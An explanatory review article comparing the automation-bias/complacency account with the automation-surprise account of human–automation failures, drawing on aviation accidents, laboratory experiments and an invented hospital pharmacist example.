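# Automation bias and distributed sensemaking: two explanations of why people and automated systems fail together

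## What needs explaining when people and automated systems fail together?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people once did. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading, cruise control holds a car's speed, and a hospital monitor tracks a patient's pulse and sounds an alarm when it drops. Such systems mostly work well, often better than a person would. But competent people still have accidents with machines that are working mostly as they should. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, explain these accidents in two ways. Some focus on the operator, who relied on the automation too much and checked it too little, while others study the people and the machine together to find what made the situation hard to understand at the time. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where automation arrived early and investigators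 publish what they find.

### From operator to supervisor

A pilot flying by hand constantly makes small corrections and feels the result of each. Once the autopilot is on, she sets a target and the autopilot makes the corrections. Her job is now to watch and to step in if something goes wrong. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, traces the worry about this change to 1974, when Thomas Sheridan and a co-author described the pilot's new role as that of a supervisory controller.

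Wiener and Curry (1980) noted in *Flight-Deck Automation* that papers on the subject routinely said machines are extremely good at moment-to-moment control, so the person should monitor them and take over in a breakdown. The same papers also said that people are poor monitors and likely to miss the critical signal. Wiener and Curry did not dispute either statement, but if both are true, the designer gives the routine work to the machine and leaves the person with a task that people do badly.

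Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reproduces a scale by Kaber and Endsley with ten levels, from manual control to full automation. They split any task into monitoring, thinking up options, choosing one and carrying it out. At the level they call supervisory control, the person still shares the monitoring and the computer does everything else.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that new automation gave pilots more to learn, because someone managing machines has to know how they behave in rare situations. Training managers told Woods and Sarter there was not enough time to teach it all. Pilots learned a set of basic modes in training and picked up the rest while flying passengers.

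### Errors, surprises and situation awareness

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a driver might keep going with the fuel gauge visibly on empty because the low-fuel light, which has burnt out, has not come on. Prinzel describes a fatal case, the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet just after take-off from Detroit on 16 August 1987, which killed 154 people and left one survivor. The jet crashed because the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The aircraft had a system to warn of this mistake, but it did not go off. Investigators blamed the crew for not using the taxi checklist and listed the warning system's failure as a contributing factor.

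A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka uses the term both for people who do not check the advice and for people who follow it although other instruments contradict it. A driver makes a commission error by obeying the satnav and turning into a road that a sign marks as closed. Such errors need not be foolish, however. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 that was at about 150 knots on its take-off run at Denver when the control column began to shake, the signal for an imminent stall. Airspeed and pitch both read normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings on take-off before. They braked, ran off the end of the runway and wrecked much of the aircraft, though nobody died. The warning was false, but Wiener and Curry thought that the crew had little choice, since the alternative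 was to take off in an aircraft that might not fly.

An automation surprise is the moment when operators notice that the automation is not doing what they expected. In Woods and Sarter's account, the problem starts earlier, when what the crew believe the system will do no longer matches what it is set to do. This can happen because of a wrong entry or a change of mode that the crew did not command. (A mode is a setting that determines how the system responds, so the same button can have different effects at different times.) Crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when it flies through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. By then there may be little time to recover. A driver experiences a milder version after pressing "resume" on the cruise control in a village, when the car accelerates towards the motorway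 speed still stored in its memory.

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Gawron describes Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and using them to predict what will happen. For example, a pilot sees a thunderstorm on the radar, knows that thunderstorms bring turbulence, and works out that the plane will reach the storm in ten minutes on its present course.

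One accident recurs throughout this literature. On a clear night in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preparing to land at Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. With the autopilot flying at 2,000 feet, the captain and first officer pulled out the light fitting to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back together. Meanwhile the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. As Wiener and Curry tell it, the crew flew into the ground without noticing the descent, although they had a full set of instruments, a view outside, a chime that sounded for the loss of altitude, and an ambiguous question from a radar operator who had seen the descent on his screen.

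In Endsley's terms, that is a failure at the first level, perception. Such failures were common. Gawron reports that Jones and Endsley reviewed 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 and found that failure to monitor was the leading problem. Pilots most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them. Over-reliance on automation, which Jones and Endsley counted separately, was a less common reason. So a pilot who is not watching the automation does not necessarily trust it too much.

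### Three kinds of trouble

Sometimes the automation breaks. The Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, had a device meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. When it sensed that an engine had lost power on take-off, it turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the plane came down in the Pacific. People died. A breakage can also be invisible to the people using the system. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) includes a case from a Miami air traffic control centre where the radar processing failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" sign also failed, and the picture in front of the controllers looked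 normal.

In other cases the automation works as designed, but in conditions its designers did not plan for. The same NASA report includes a pilot's account of a landing at San Francisco in July 1976. The flaps had jammed part-way, and he chose to descend faster than usual for a while so that he could steady the aircraft two miles out. This set off the ground proximity warning system, which calls "pull up" when an aircraft sinks too fast near the ground. The system had measured the sink rate correctly, but its designers had not allowed for a crew with a good reason to sink that fast. The pilots also had no way to silence the voice, which drowned out their speed and height calls to each other and all talk with the tower. They landed safely. Wiener and Curry still credit the system with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain.

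In other cases, the automation works properly but its users misread what it is doing. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, quote an airline pilot who programmed a new approach into the flight computer when he was already on the approach. In the navigation mode then active, the aircraft can turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot understood why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Woods and Sarter found that designers usually replied to such events by saying the system had "performed as designed", which is true but does little to help the pilot.

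Real events are hard to sort into these kinds. Wiener and Curry took four short reports from a cockpit newsletter. In one, the aircraft levelled off with the engines idling and slowed almost to a stall before anybody noticed. In another, the aircraft turned the wrong way over a checkpoint, and although the pilot noticed at once, it had turned more than 45 degrees before he acted. Wiener and Curry could not tell how far faulty hardware, a wrong setting or a wrong expectation was to blame. The distinction still matters because researchers on the two sides have tended to study different problems, which probably explains some of their disagreement. Laboratory studies of complacency typically make the automation fail and measure whether people notice, while work on automation surprise is largely about automation that has not failed.

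### Where the two accounts came from

The first line of research began with the term "complacency", which air safety people were already using in the 1970s. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977) list a paper titled "Complacency - It Kills". An early description reprinted in Aerossurance's *Complacency* treated it as something of a paradox, because experience, training and knowledge were supposed to bring it on, and crews then hurried through their checklists and stopped watching their instruments.

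NASA gave the word "complacency" a more official standing. In April 1976 it opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which anyone in aviation could send a confidential report of something that had gone wrong. The system received 1,464 reports in its first three months, most of them from pilots and other aircrew. Prinzel cites the manual for coding these reports, by Charles Billings and four colleagues, as the source of the definition that later writers repeat. It defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Applying this definition requires someone to judge that the assumption was unjustified.

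The link between complacency and automation soon became explicit. Wiener and Curry printed a letter from a training manager who had seen good first officers become inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When they moved back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, his airline had to double part of their training time. One manager's impression is weak evidence, and inactivity could just as well mean rusty skills as misplaced trust. Wiener saw this difficulty, and in a 1981 paper titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" he described the state as one with "a low index of suspicion" and proposed proper research on it, so that the industry could find countermeasures. The *Complacency* entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, still records the complaint that the term lacks a precise definition.

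Psychologists took up the proposal. By 1989 they were testing people on simulated air traffic displays and making the automated aid fail, and in 1993 Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published the experiment that became the model for later ones. Skitka and Kathleen Mosier of NASA studied automation bias, their name for using an automated system's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined the two lines of research in a model that explains much of both by how a person allocates attention.

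The second line goes back to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) recall how the accident drew engineers, psychologists and regulators into a long argument about what "human error" means. They argue that an investigation should start with the operator's mistake, but that investigators too often stop there. They acknowledge a weakness of this view in the book's opening parable, in which a man types the wrong number and his machine blows up. Some enlightened people blame the managers and designers, who reply that they had deadlines and could not have known, and ask what they should do differently next time. The enlightened people answer hesitantly.

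This group drew its best material from the cockpit. By 1989 Wiener had collected the questions pilots asked about their new equipment, including the one that became best known, "What is it doing now?" Over the following years, Nadine Sarter and David Woods used simulators, surveys and incident reports to study pilots who had lost track of which mode their automation was in. The term "automation surprise" is usually traced to a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings, *Automation surprises* (1997). Woods and Sarter concluded that a surprise is a breakdown in coordination between crew and automation, and is most likely when three things coincide: the system acts without an immediate command, the crew don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. This work belongs to cognitive systems engineering, whose practitioners treat people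 and machines as one unit of analysis, a joint cognitive system, because the two control a process together. Rankin, Woltjer and Field's 2016 crew–aircraft model is a recent example from the field.

The two lines of research were never fully separate. Wiener called for the research on complacency and also recorded the pilots' questions. Billings led the team that produced the 1976 definition and, two decades later, co-wrote the chapter on automation surprises. Even in the first quarterly report, he and his colleagues wrote that the human problems of automation lay in warnings and in coordination among the people who shared the system.

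The two accounts now disagree about whether the cause lies in how one person allocated attention or in how people and machines coordinated. They therefore disagree about the remedy. The first would make operators less prone to rely on automation without checking it, while the second would change what the automation shows them and prepare crews for ambiguous situations. For the L-1011 over Miami, the first remedy is a pilot who keeps watching the altimeter regardless of the bulb, and the second is an autopilot that gives the crew more than a chime when it stops holding altitude.

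## How does the automation-bias account explain a breakdown?

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition of automation bias, in which people use the machine's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort, so the definition suggests that people rely on the machine to spare themselves work.

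Dzindolet and colleagues begin with the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a nearby radio beacon, and the flight computer listed the matching beacons, with one at Bogotá at the top. Out of habit, the crew chose the first one. The Bogotá beacon was behind them, so the aircraft began to turn round and soon hit a mountain. Accepting the computer's first suggestion took less effort than checking where the beacon was.

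More recent definitions are often looser. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This definition is harder to apply because it requires first specifying how much reliance would have been right.

### Three proposed causes

Mosier and Skitka suggested three reasons why people might use a machine's answer in place of their own checking. The simplest is that people save mental effort where they can, and using the machine's answer is easier than checking. In the extreme case they adopt the answer at once, but perhaps more often they just give it too much weight. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated aid gave pilots a poor flight plan, and many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had no aid.

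Dzindolet and colleagues' own evidence comes from students who looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three-quarters of a second. When students saw a computer's verdict before answering, they were wrong 27% of the time when the computer was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. So they were more likely to go along with a bad verdict than to reject a good one. In other experiments, students answered first, saw the verdicts afterwards, and then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons on their own answers or the computer's. Of those who learned that the computer had done far better, 81% still chose their own. This suggests that the machine's answer influences people most when they see it before forming their own. But Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence indirect, and the two groups were making different kinds of choice.

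The effort-saving explanation is still current. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, calls the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. The explanation is not specific to machines, and Dzindolet and colleagues would expect people to rely on another person's answer in the same way.

Mosier and Skitka's next suggestion is specific to machines. People may believe that a computer is a better judge than they are. Before starting the task, some of the students predicted how many mistakes their helper would make in 200 photographs. They expected about 14 from the computer and about 46 from a fellow student, although they had been told that the helper was not perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues add that reliance depends on how people rate the machine compared with themselves. Someone who thinks highly of the computer but even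 more highly of her own eyesight will ignore it, which would help to explain why people also reject good advice.

The remaining suggestion is that people share responsibility with the machine. People often work less hard in a group, especially when they think the others can manage without them. An operator with a very reliable machine may feel dispensable in the same way. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that this would matter less when the stakes are high. They thought over-reliance might disappear in combat, and noted that some Gulf War soldiers had reported turning their automated systems off. But if complacency explains any airline accidents, high stakes can't fully protect against it.

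Skitka found some support for both of these suggestions. In her experiment, students flew simulated flights with an imperfect monitoring aid. Those who made more omission and commission errors were more likely to say that the aid made them more accurate and let them off-load responsibility. But the students were asked after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had used the aid.

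One person can easily have all three motives. But the motives don't explain why the same operator, with the same beliefs and dislike of effort, will check a machine carefully on Tuesday and hardly at all on Friday.

### From a tendency to an error

Parasuraman and Manzey tried to explain this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. Their integrated model covers both complacency, such as when an operator stops looking at the gauges, and automation bias, such as when an operator accepts a diagnosis without looking at the readings. It combines them because the operator does much the same thing in both cases. The model describes how operators come to do this and what happens next.

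In an invented case, a hospital pharmacist approves prescriptions using software that compares each dose with the patient's record. The software shows a green tick if the dose looks safe and suggests another dose if it doesn't. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so the right dose depends on how well the kidneys are working. The pharmacist knows that new kidney results sometimes reach the laboratory's page hours before they reach the patient's record, so she is supposed to open that page for each patient.

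The model begins with what Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential, a tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular system. This tendency depends partly on the system's properties, including how reliable it is and how much of the job it does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an automated aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Wrong information harmed the pilots' performance more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only showed where the ice was. Consistency seems to matter too. In Parasuraman's early experiments, people relied too much on an aid whose reliability was constant, even when it was constantly poor, but not on one whose reliability varied.

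Personal traits and past experience also affect complacency potential. Some people trust technology more than others or have less confidence in their own judgement, and these traits include the tendency Mosier and Skitka describe, to credit machines with superior ability. The pharmacist likes the software and thinks it is better at arithmetic than she is. In eight months she has never seen it make a mistake. Her complacency potential is high, but on a quiet Tuesday she still opens the laboratory page for every patient.

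Being inclined to skip checks is therefore different from skipping them. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) describes an experiment in which 90 people solved traffic-route problems with advice from an AI system, which gave some of them reasons for its advice. The reasons made people less inclined to use the system to lighten their workload, which is one part of complacency potential, but their behaviour became more complacent. A questionnaire about attitudes is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people checked. The result also fits the model slightly awkwardly, because the model allows potential and behaviour to differ but offers no obvious reason for them to move in opposite directions.

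The situation turns the potential into behaviour, chiefly through the person's workload and their state, such as how tired or motivated they are. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This makes sense, because the automated task seems able to run without supervision. On Friday evening the pharmacist's colleague is off sick, two wards need medicines before patients can go home, and the phone keeps ringing. The pharmacist stops opening the laboratory page for patients with a green tick.

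Parasuraman and Manzey would say that the pharmacist now has an attentional bias, meaning that she gives too little attention to the information that could show the software to be wrong. She could have this bias and still open every page, because people can look at information, or call it up, without taking in what it says. This is known as looking without seeing. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. A computer log of the pages the pharmacist opened might therefore make her look more careful than she was.

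As a result, the pharmacist loses situation awareness. She knows which prescriptions have green ticks, but no longer knows how well her patients' kidneys are working. For the moment this does no harm. She approves sixty prescriptions, the software is right about all of them, and the patients get their medicines sooner than if she had checked.

Then a patient's kidneys begin to fail. The new result is on the laboratory page, but the software is still using Monday's. It shows a green tick for a dose that is now dangerous, and the pharmacist approves it. This is an omission error. If the doctor had seen the new result and prescribed a low dose, the software would have suggested raising it, and the pharmacist might have made a commission error by agreeing. Her attention would have been the same in both cases, which is why Parasuraman and Manzey thought one model could cover both errors.

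### The two feedback loops

If the software makes no mistakes on Friday, the pharmacist learns that she can skip the laboratory page and go home on time. The following week she trusts the software a little more and checks a little less, and again nothing goes wrong. Manzey and colleagues compare this to what other researchers call "learned carelessness". It is a positive feedback loop, meaning that it amplifies itself. A more reliable machine strengthens the loop because skipped checks have consequences less often.

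The other loop works in the opposite direction, because experiencing a failure lowers complacency potential. If a ward doctor catches the dangerous dose and phones the pharmacy, the pharmacist will trust the software less and will probably open the laboratory page for every patient for some time. But the more reliable the software is, the longer she may go without such a correction.

Manzey and colleagues tested both loops with 88 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row before giving a wrong one.

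The loop that starts with a failure led to better checking and fewer errors. After an early failure, the students' trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even after their trust had recovered. Across all the sessions, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

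There was much less support for learned carelessness. Students' trust rose while the aid kept being right, but they did not check significantly less as time went on. A longer run of good advice also did not make them more likely to follow bad advice. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 out of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 out of 22 did so after twenty. These numbers are too small to show that experience made people more careful.

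The experiment may have been too short, as its longer sessions lasted two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work, and Wiener and Curry's training manager spoke of eight or nine months. Learned carelessness may well be real, but this experiment supports it only as a description of trust.

### What the model leaves out

Parasuraman and Manzey exclude cases in which the operator lacks the knowledge to check the machine. If nobody had told the pharmacist that the software might be using an old kidney result, she would have approved the same dangerous dose however much attention she paid. More attention would not help a pilot who has never learned about the mode the autopilot is in, either. This exclusion is large in practice, since Woods and Sarter found that airlines left pilots to learn many of the modes on the job.

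They also exclude biases that do not come from attention. Someone may read the contradictory information, understand it, and follow the machine anyway because they think it is more likely to be right. This was rare among the students in the life-support experiment. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed and 4 had opened them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain his decision.

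Weighing the evidence and siding with the automation may be more common in other settings. The Denver pilots who braked for a false stall warning had normal readings in front of them. If they took those readings in, they weighed the evidence and chose the warning, and the model does not cover their case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes discounting contradictory information in its definition of automation bias. A finding about AI advice can therefore be called "automation bias" and still provide little evidence about this model.

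Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency and automation bias to a "dynamic interaction of personal, situational, and automation-related characteristics", so critics who say the account blames the individual give an incomplete description of their model. In effect, they deny that automation bias is just another type of human error. They found it in both experts and beginners, so it is hard to attribute to a few careless people. The pharmacist's hospital could act on the model without changing her, by making the software show the date of each kidney result or by finding cover for her sick colleague.

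Still, the complaint has some basis. Every influence in the model affects one person's attention, and the sequence ends with her error. The model includes the software's designers, the laboratory and the ward doctor only through their effect on how closely she was looking.

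## What have experiments shown about complacency and automation bias?

An early laboratory test of complacency did not find any. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a mock radar screen for two hours. The students' hardest job was to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, which meant constantly comparing the numbers beside 16 aircraft. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs. They were told that the aid would probably miss a few and that catching those was an important part of the task. The aid missed two pairs on a collision course, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

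Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the students with the aid would come to depend on it and miss more of these conflicts, particularly late in the session. But the 20 students with the aid noticed 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (two for each student), and the 20 without it noticed 36 of 40. The aid did slow students down the first time it failed. They took an average of 28 seconds to notice the conflict, compared with 14 seconds for the other group. Near the end, the gap had narrowed to 26 seconds versus 24, mostly because the students without the aid had become slower.

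Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students with the aid saw themselves as its backup and so stayed alert. But the students also had little reason to look away, since everything they had to do was on one screen.

### Watching the automation while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on a computer flight simulation, with 40 participants in all. In the main experiment, participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% throughout for some participants, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others.

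Participants whose automated routine had constant reliability noticed 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to monitor, they noticed nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied. So people became complacent only when they had other work, which may be why Thackray and Touchstone found so little complacency.

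It is odd that people relied on a routine that missed nearly half of the malfunctions. They may not have known how bad it was, because someone who overlooks a failure may never learn that it happened. This would also help explain why varying the reliability made a difference, if people caught some failures when the routine was less reliable and stayed suspicious afterwards. But this is a guess about what the participants were thinking.

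Both versions of the routine failed much more often than equipment in a real cockpit. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested people with automation that failed only once in a half-hour session, in either the first ten minutes or the last ten. People doing several tasks were more likely to miss the failure, especially if it came late. A single failure per session is closer to real work, but it gives only one observation per participant.

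In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman tested professional air traffic controllers in a simulation of a future traffic system, with an aid that warned them of conflicts. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without an aid. Recordings of their eye movements showed that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. This is better evidence for the attention account than the missed conflict alone, because a person can miss something for many reasons. Still, eye movements can't show whether the controllers took in what they looked at.

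### Missed failures and false alarms in the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without any alert, and the pilots missed 55% of these failures. On one flight, a warning message falsely indicated an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) adds that the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. None of the five showed a fire, but every pilot shut the engine down.

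The pilots' accounts did not match what they had done. In a questionnaire after the flights, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Yet 67% remembered seeing at least one other sign. They may have filled in the signs that normally accompany an engine fire, and so sincerely believed that they had checked. Investigators who interview a crew after an accident have the same problem, and they usually have no recording of where the pilots looked.

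It is harder to say how much of this behaviour was due to automation, because Mosier and colleagues had no comparison group flying without the automated message. Pilots might also shut down an engine after hearing an old-fashioned fire bell. Aviation Today describes a separate experiment in which 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

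Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made a more direct comparison in an experiment published in 1999. They had 80 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while pressing buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that indicated when to press. There were 100 such events in a little over an hour. The aid gave no instruction for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

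The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while the students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. These effects are large, especially given that the correct answer was on the screen and the students knew which source to believe.

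But the aid also made the students better at the task overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. The 3% figure also makes unaided monitoring look better than it was, because Skitka counted any response to an event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students without it responded correctly to only about 72, and students with it to about 83. Someone deciding whether to use the aid would also need to know how serious the errors are, because five more correct responses would not make up for a new error that crashed the aircraft.

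The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of the events, when it actually announced 94%.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Skitka's results suggest that a wrong instruction does more harm than no instruction, but the percentages are not directly comparable because the students had to notice different things in the two cases. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two problems more carefully. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process with an aid that was right several times in a row and then, without warning, gave either a wrong diagnosis or none.

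Wrong diagnoses reduced accuracy much more than missing diagnoses did. People who suddenly had no diagnosis took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but they could see that they had to diagnose the problem themselves. People don't get that cue when an aid fails to raise an alarm, like the one that monitored the gauges in Skitka's experiment. The diagnosis experiment is therefore better evidence about losing advice on a known problem than about omission errors in general.

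Sarter and Schroeder's simulator study of aircraft icing also found that pilots chose the right response more often with correct information from an aid than without an aid. When the information was incorrect, they did worse than without an aid, mainly because they followed it when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues note that a 2007 study of military command decisions by Rovira and colleagues also found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response.

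Other experiments did not find this difference between aids that recommend a response and aids that only give information. In a life-support simulation with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found complacency and automation bias regardless of how much of the job the aid did. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people with the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses, although their time pressure also differed. The icing study is therefore good evidence that wrong advice harms pilots' decisions, but weaker evidence that recommendations are always more dangerous than information.

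### Mammography and the size of the effect

Researchers have also looked for automation bias outside the cockpit. Some radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues gave readers a set of mammograms that included many cancers the software had failed to mark. Readers who had the software's marks found fewer of these cancers than readers who saw the same images without the marks. Readers with the software may have taken the lack of a mark to mean that an area was clear, which would be an omission error.

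Later work by the same research group complicates this result. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a larger trial in 2013 and found that the software helped weaker readers find relatively easy cancers but made the strongest readers worse at finding difficult ones. An average over all readers could hide both effects. Skill does not seem to reliably protect people from automation bias, and the best readers may have the most to lose because they could have found the difficult cancers without help.

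The strength of automation bias varies greatly between experiments. Manzey and colleagues mention two life-support experiments in which 21% and 75% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Ethical Psychology (2026), a blog, summarises an older review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. The review's pooled estimate was that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

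Recent studies of AI advice report lower figures. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) reports 9% for the general public and 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports about 7% for medical experts. These lower figures do not mean that people have become less susceptible. The 7% is the share of all 560 assessments with AI support in which an expert abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one, and that total includes assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Skitka's 65% counts only the occasions when the aid gave a wrong instruction.

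### Making people accountable

If people check less because a machine seems to share their responsibility, holding them responsible should reduce their errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on students in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who did not.

In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, however, making some professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Still, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors.

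Both results could be right. Students in a laboratory are not normally accountable for what they do, so an experimenter can easily make them feel accountable, whereas pilots already have their licences and passengers to think about. The association among pilots is weaker evidence, because Mosier and colleagues found it only by going back through the data. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, in which case telling an unconscientious pilot that he is accountable would have little effect.

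### Showing how confident the system is

An aid could instead show people when its advice is doubtful. McGuirl and Sarter tried this in 2006, using a simulated flight in icing conditions. Half of their 30 pilots saw a display of the aid's confidence that changed during the flight, while the others knew only its overall reliability. The pilots with the changing display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

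This remedy has an advantage over telling people to be careful, because a pilot can't check every piece of advice equally thoroughly and the display helps her choose when to investigate. Wickens and colleagues also recommend that decision aids show when their confidence is low. Measures that help, according to the review that Ethical Psychology summarises, include updating confidence levels, adjusting the position of advice on the screen, and giving people information instead of a recommendation.

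A confidence display helps only if the displayed confidence falls when the system is likely to be wrong. The pharmacist's software, still using Monday's kidney result, might have displayed 99% confidence in a dangerous dose. The display could then do harm by giving the pharmacist another reason not to open the laboratory page.

### Training, reminders and a second person

Skitka's group tested several simpler remedies on 144 students, using the same simulated flying task. The group told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third of the students also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

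Neither the on-screen reminder nor simply telling students that they must check made a difference. Explaining the errors helped only when the aid gave wrong instructions. Out of six opportunities to follow a wrong instruction (a commission error), students who had heard the explanation did so 2.59 times on average, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could check. Both groups missed equally many events when the aid was silent.

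That difference makes sense if the training gave students a reason to question an instruction once it appeared. When the aid gives no instruction, students have to remember to check the gauges unprompted. The improvement was limited even for wrong instructions, since trained students still followed more than two in five.

Adding a second crew member did not help, either. Skitka's experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, each made up of a pilot and a co-pilot. Skitka had told both members of each pair to monitor the system, but the pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Each member may have left the checking to the other, as people often do in groups.

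The pairs were not much like an airline crew, though. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Both were students with a few minutes' practice, while airline pilots train in formal procedures for checking each other's actions. Skitka reports that errors persisted in a companion experiment with two-pilot crews, but that experiment had no lone pilots for comparison. The evidence shows that adding a person is not enough by itself, but a trained crew with well-designed procedures might still do better than one pilot.

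Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their conclusion about training is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but Skitka's results suggest that the right sort of training can reduce commission errors. Letting people experience a failure also improved checking in the life-support experiments, and more practice with a system that works perfectly would not give them that experience.

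### Trust and monitoring

In 1996, Muir and Moray reported experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant used the automatic controls more, and monitored them less, when they trusted them. This fits the idea that complacency means trusting a machine too much. But FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Lee and colleagues tried to repeat the work in 2021 and found different patterns.

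Broader evidence also suggests that the link is weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. They point out that trust is an attitude and dependence is a behaviour, so different things can affect them. For example, a pharmacist who distrusts her software may still accept its answer when she is too busy to check, and one who trusts it may check because the hospital requires it.

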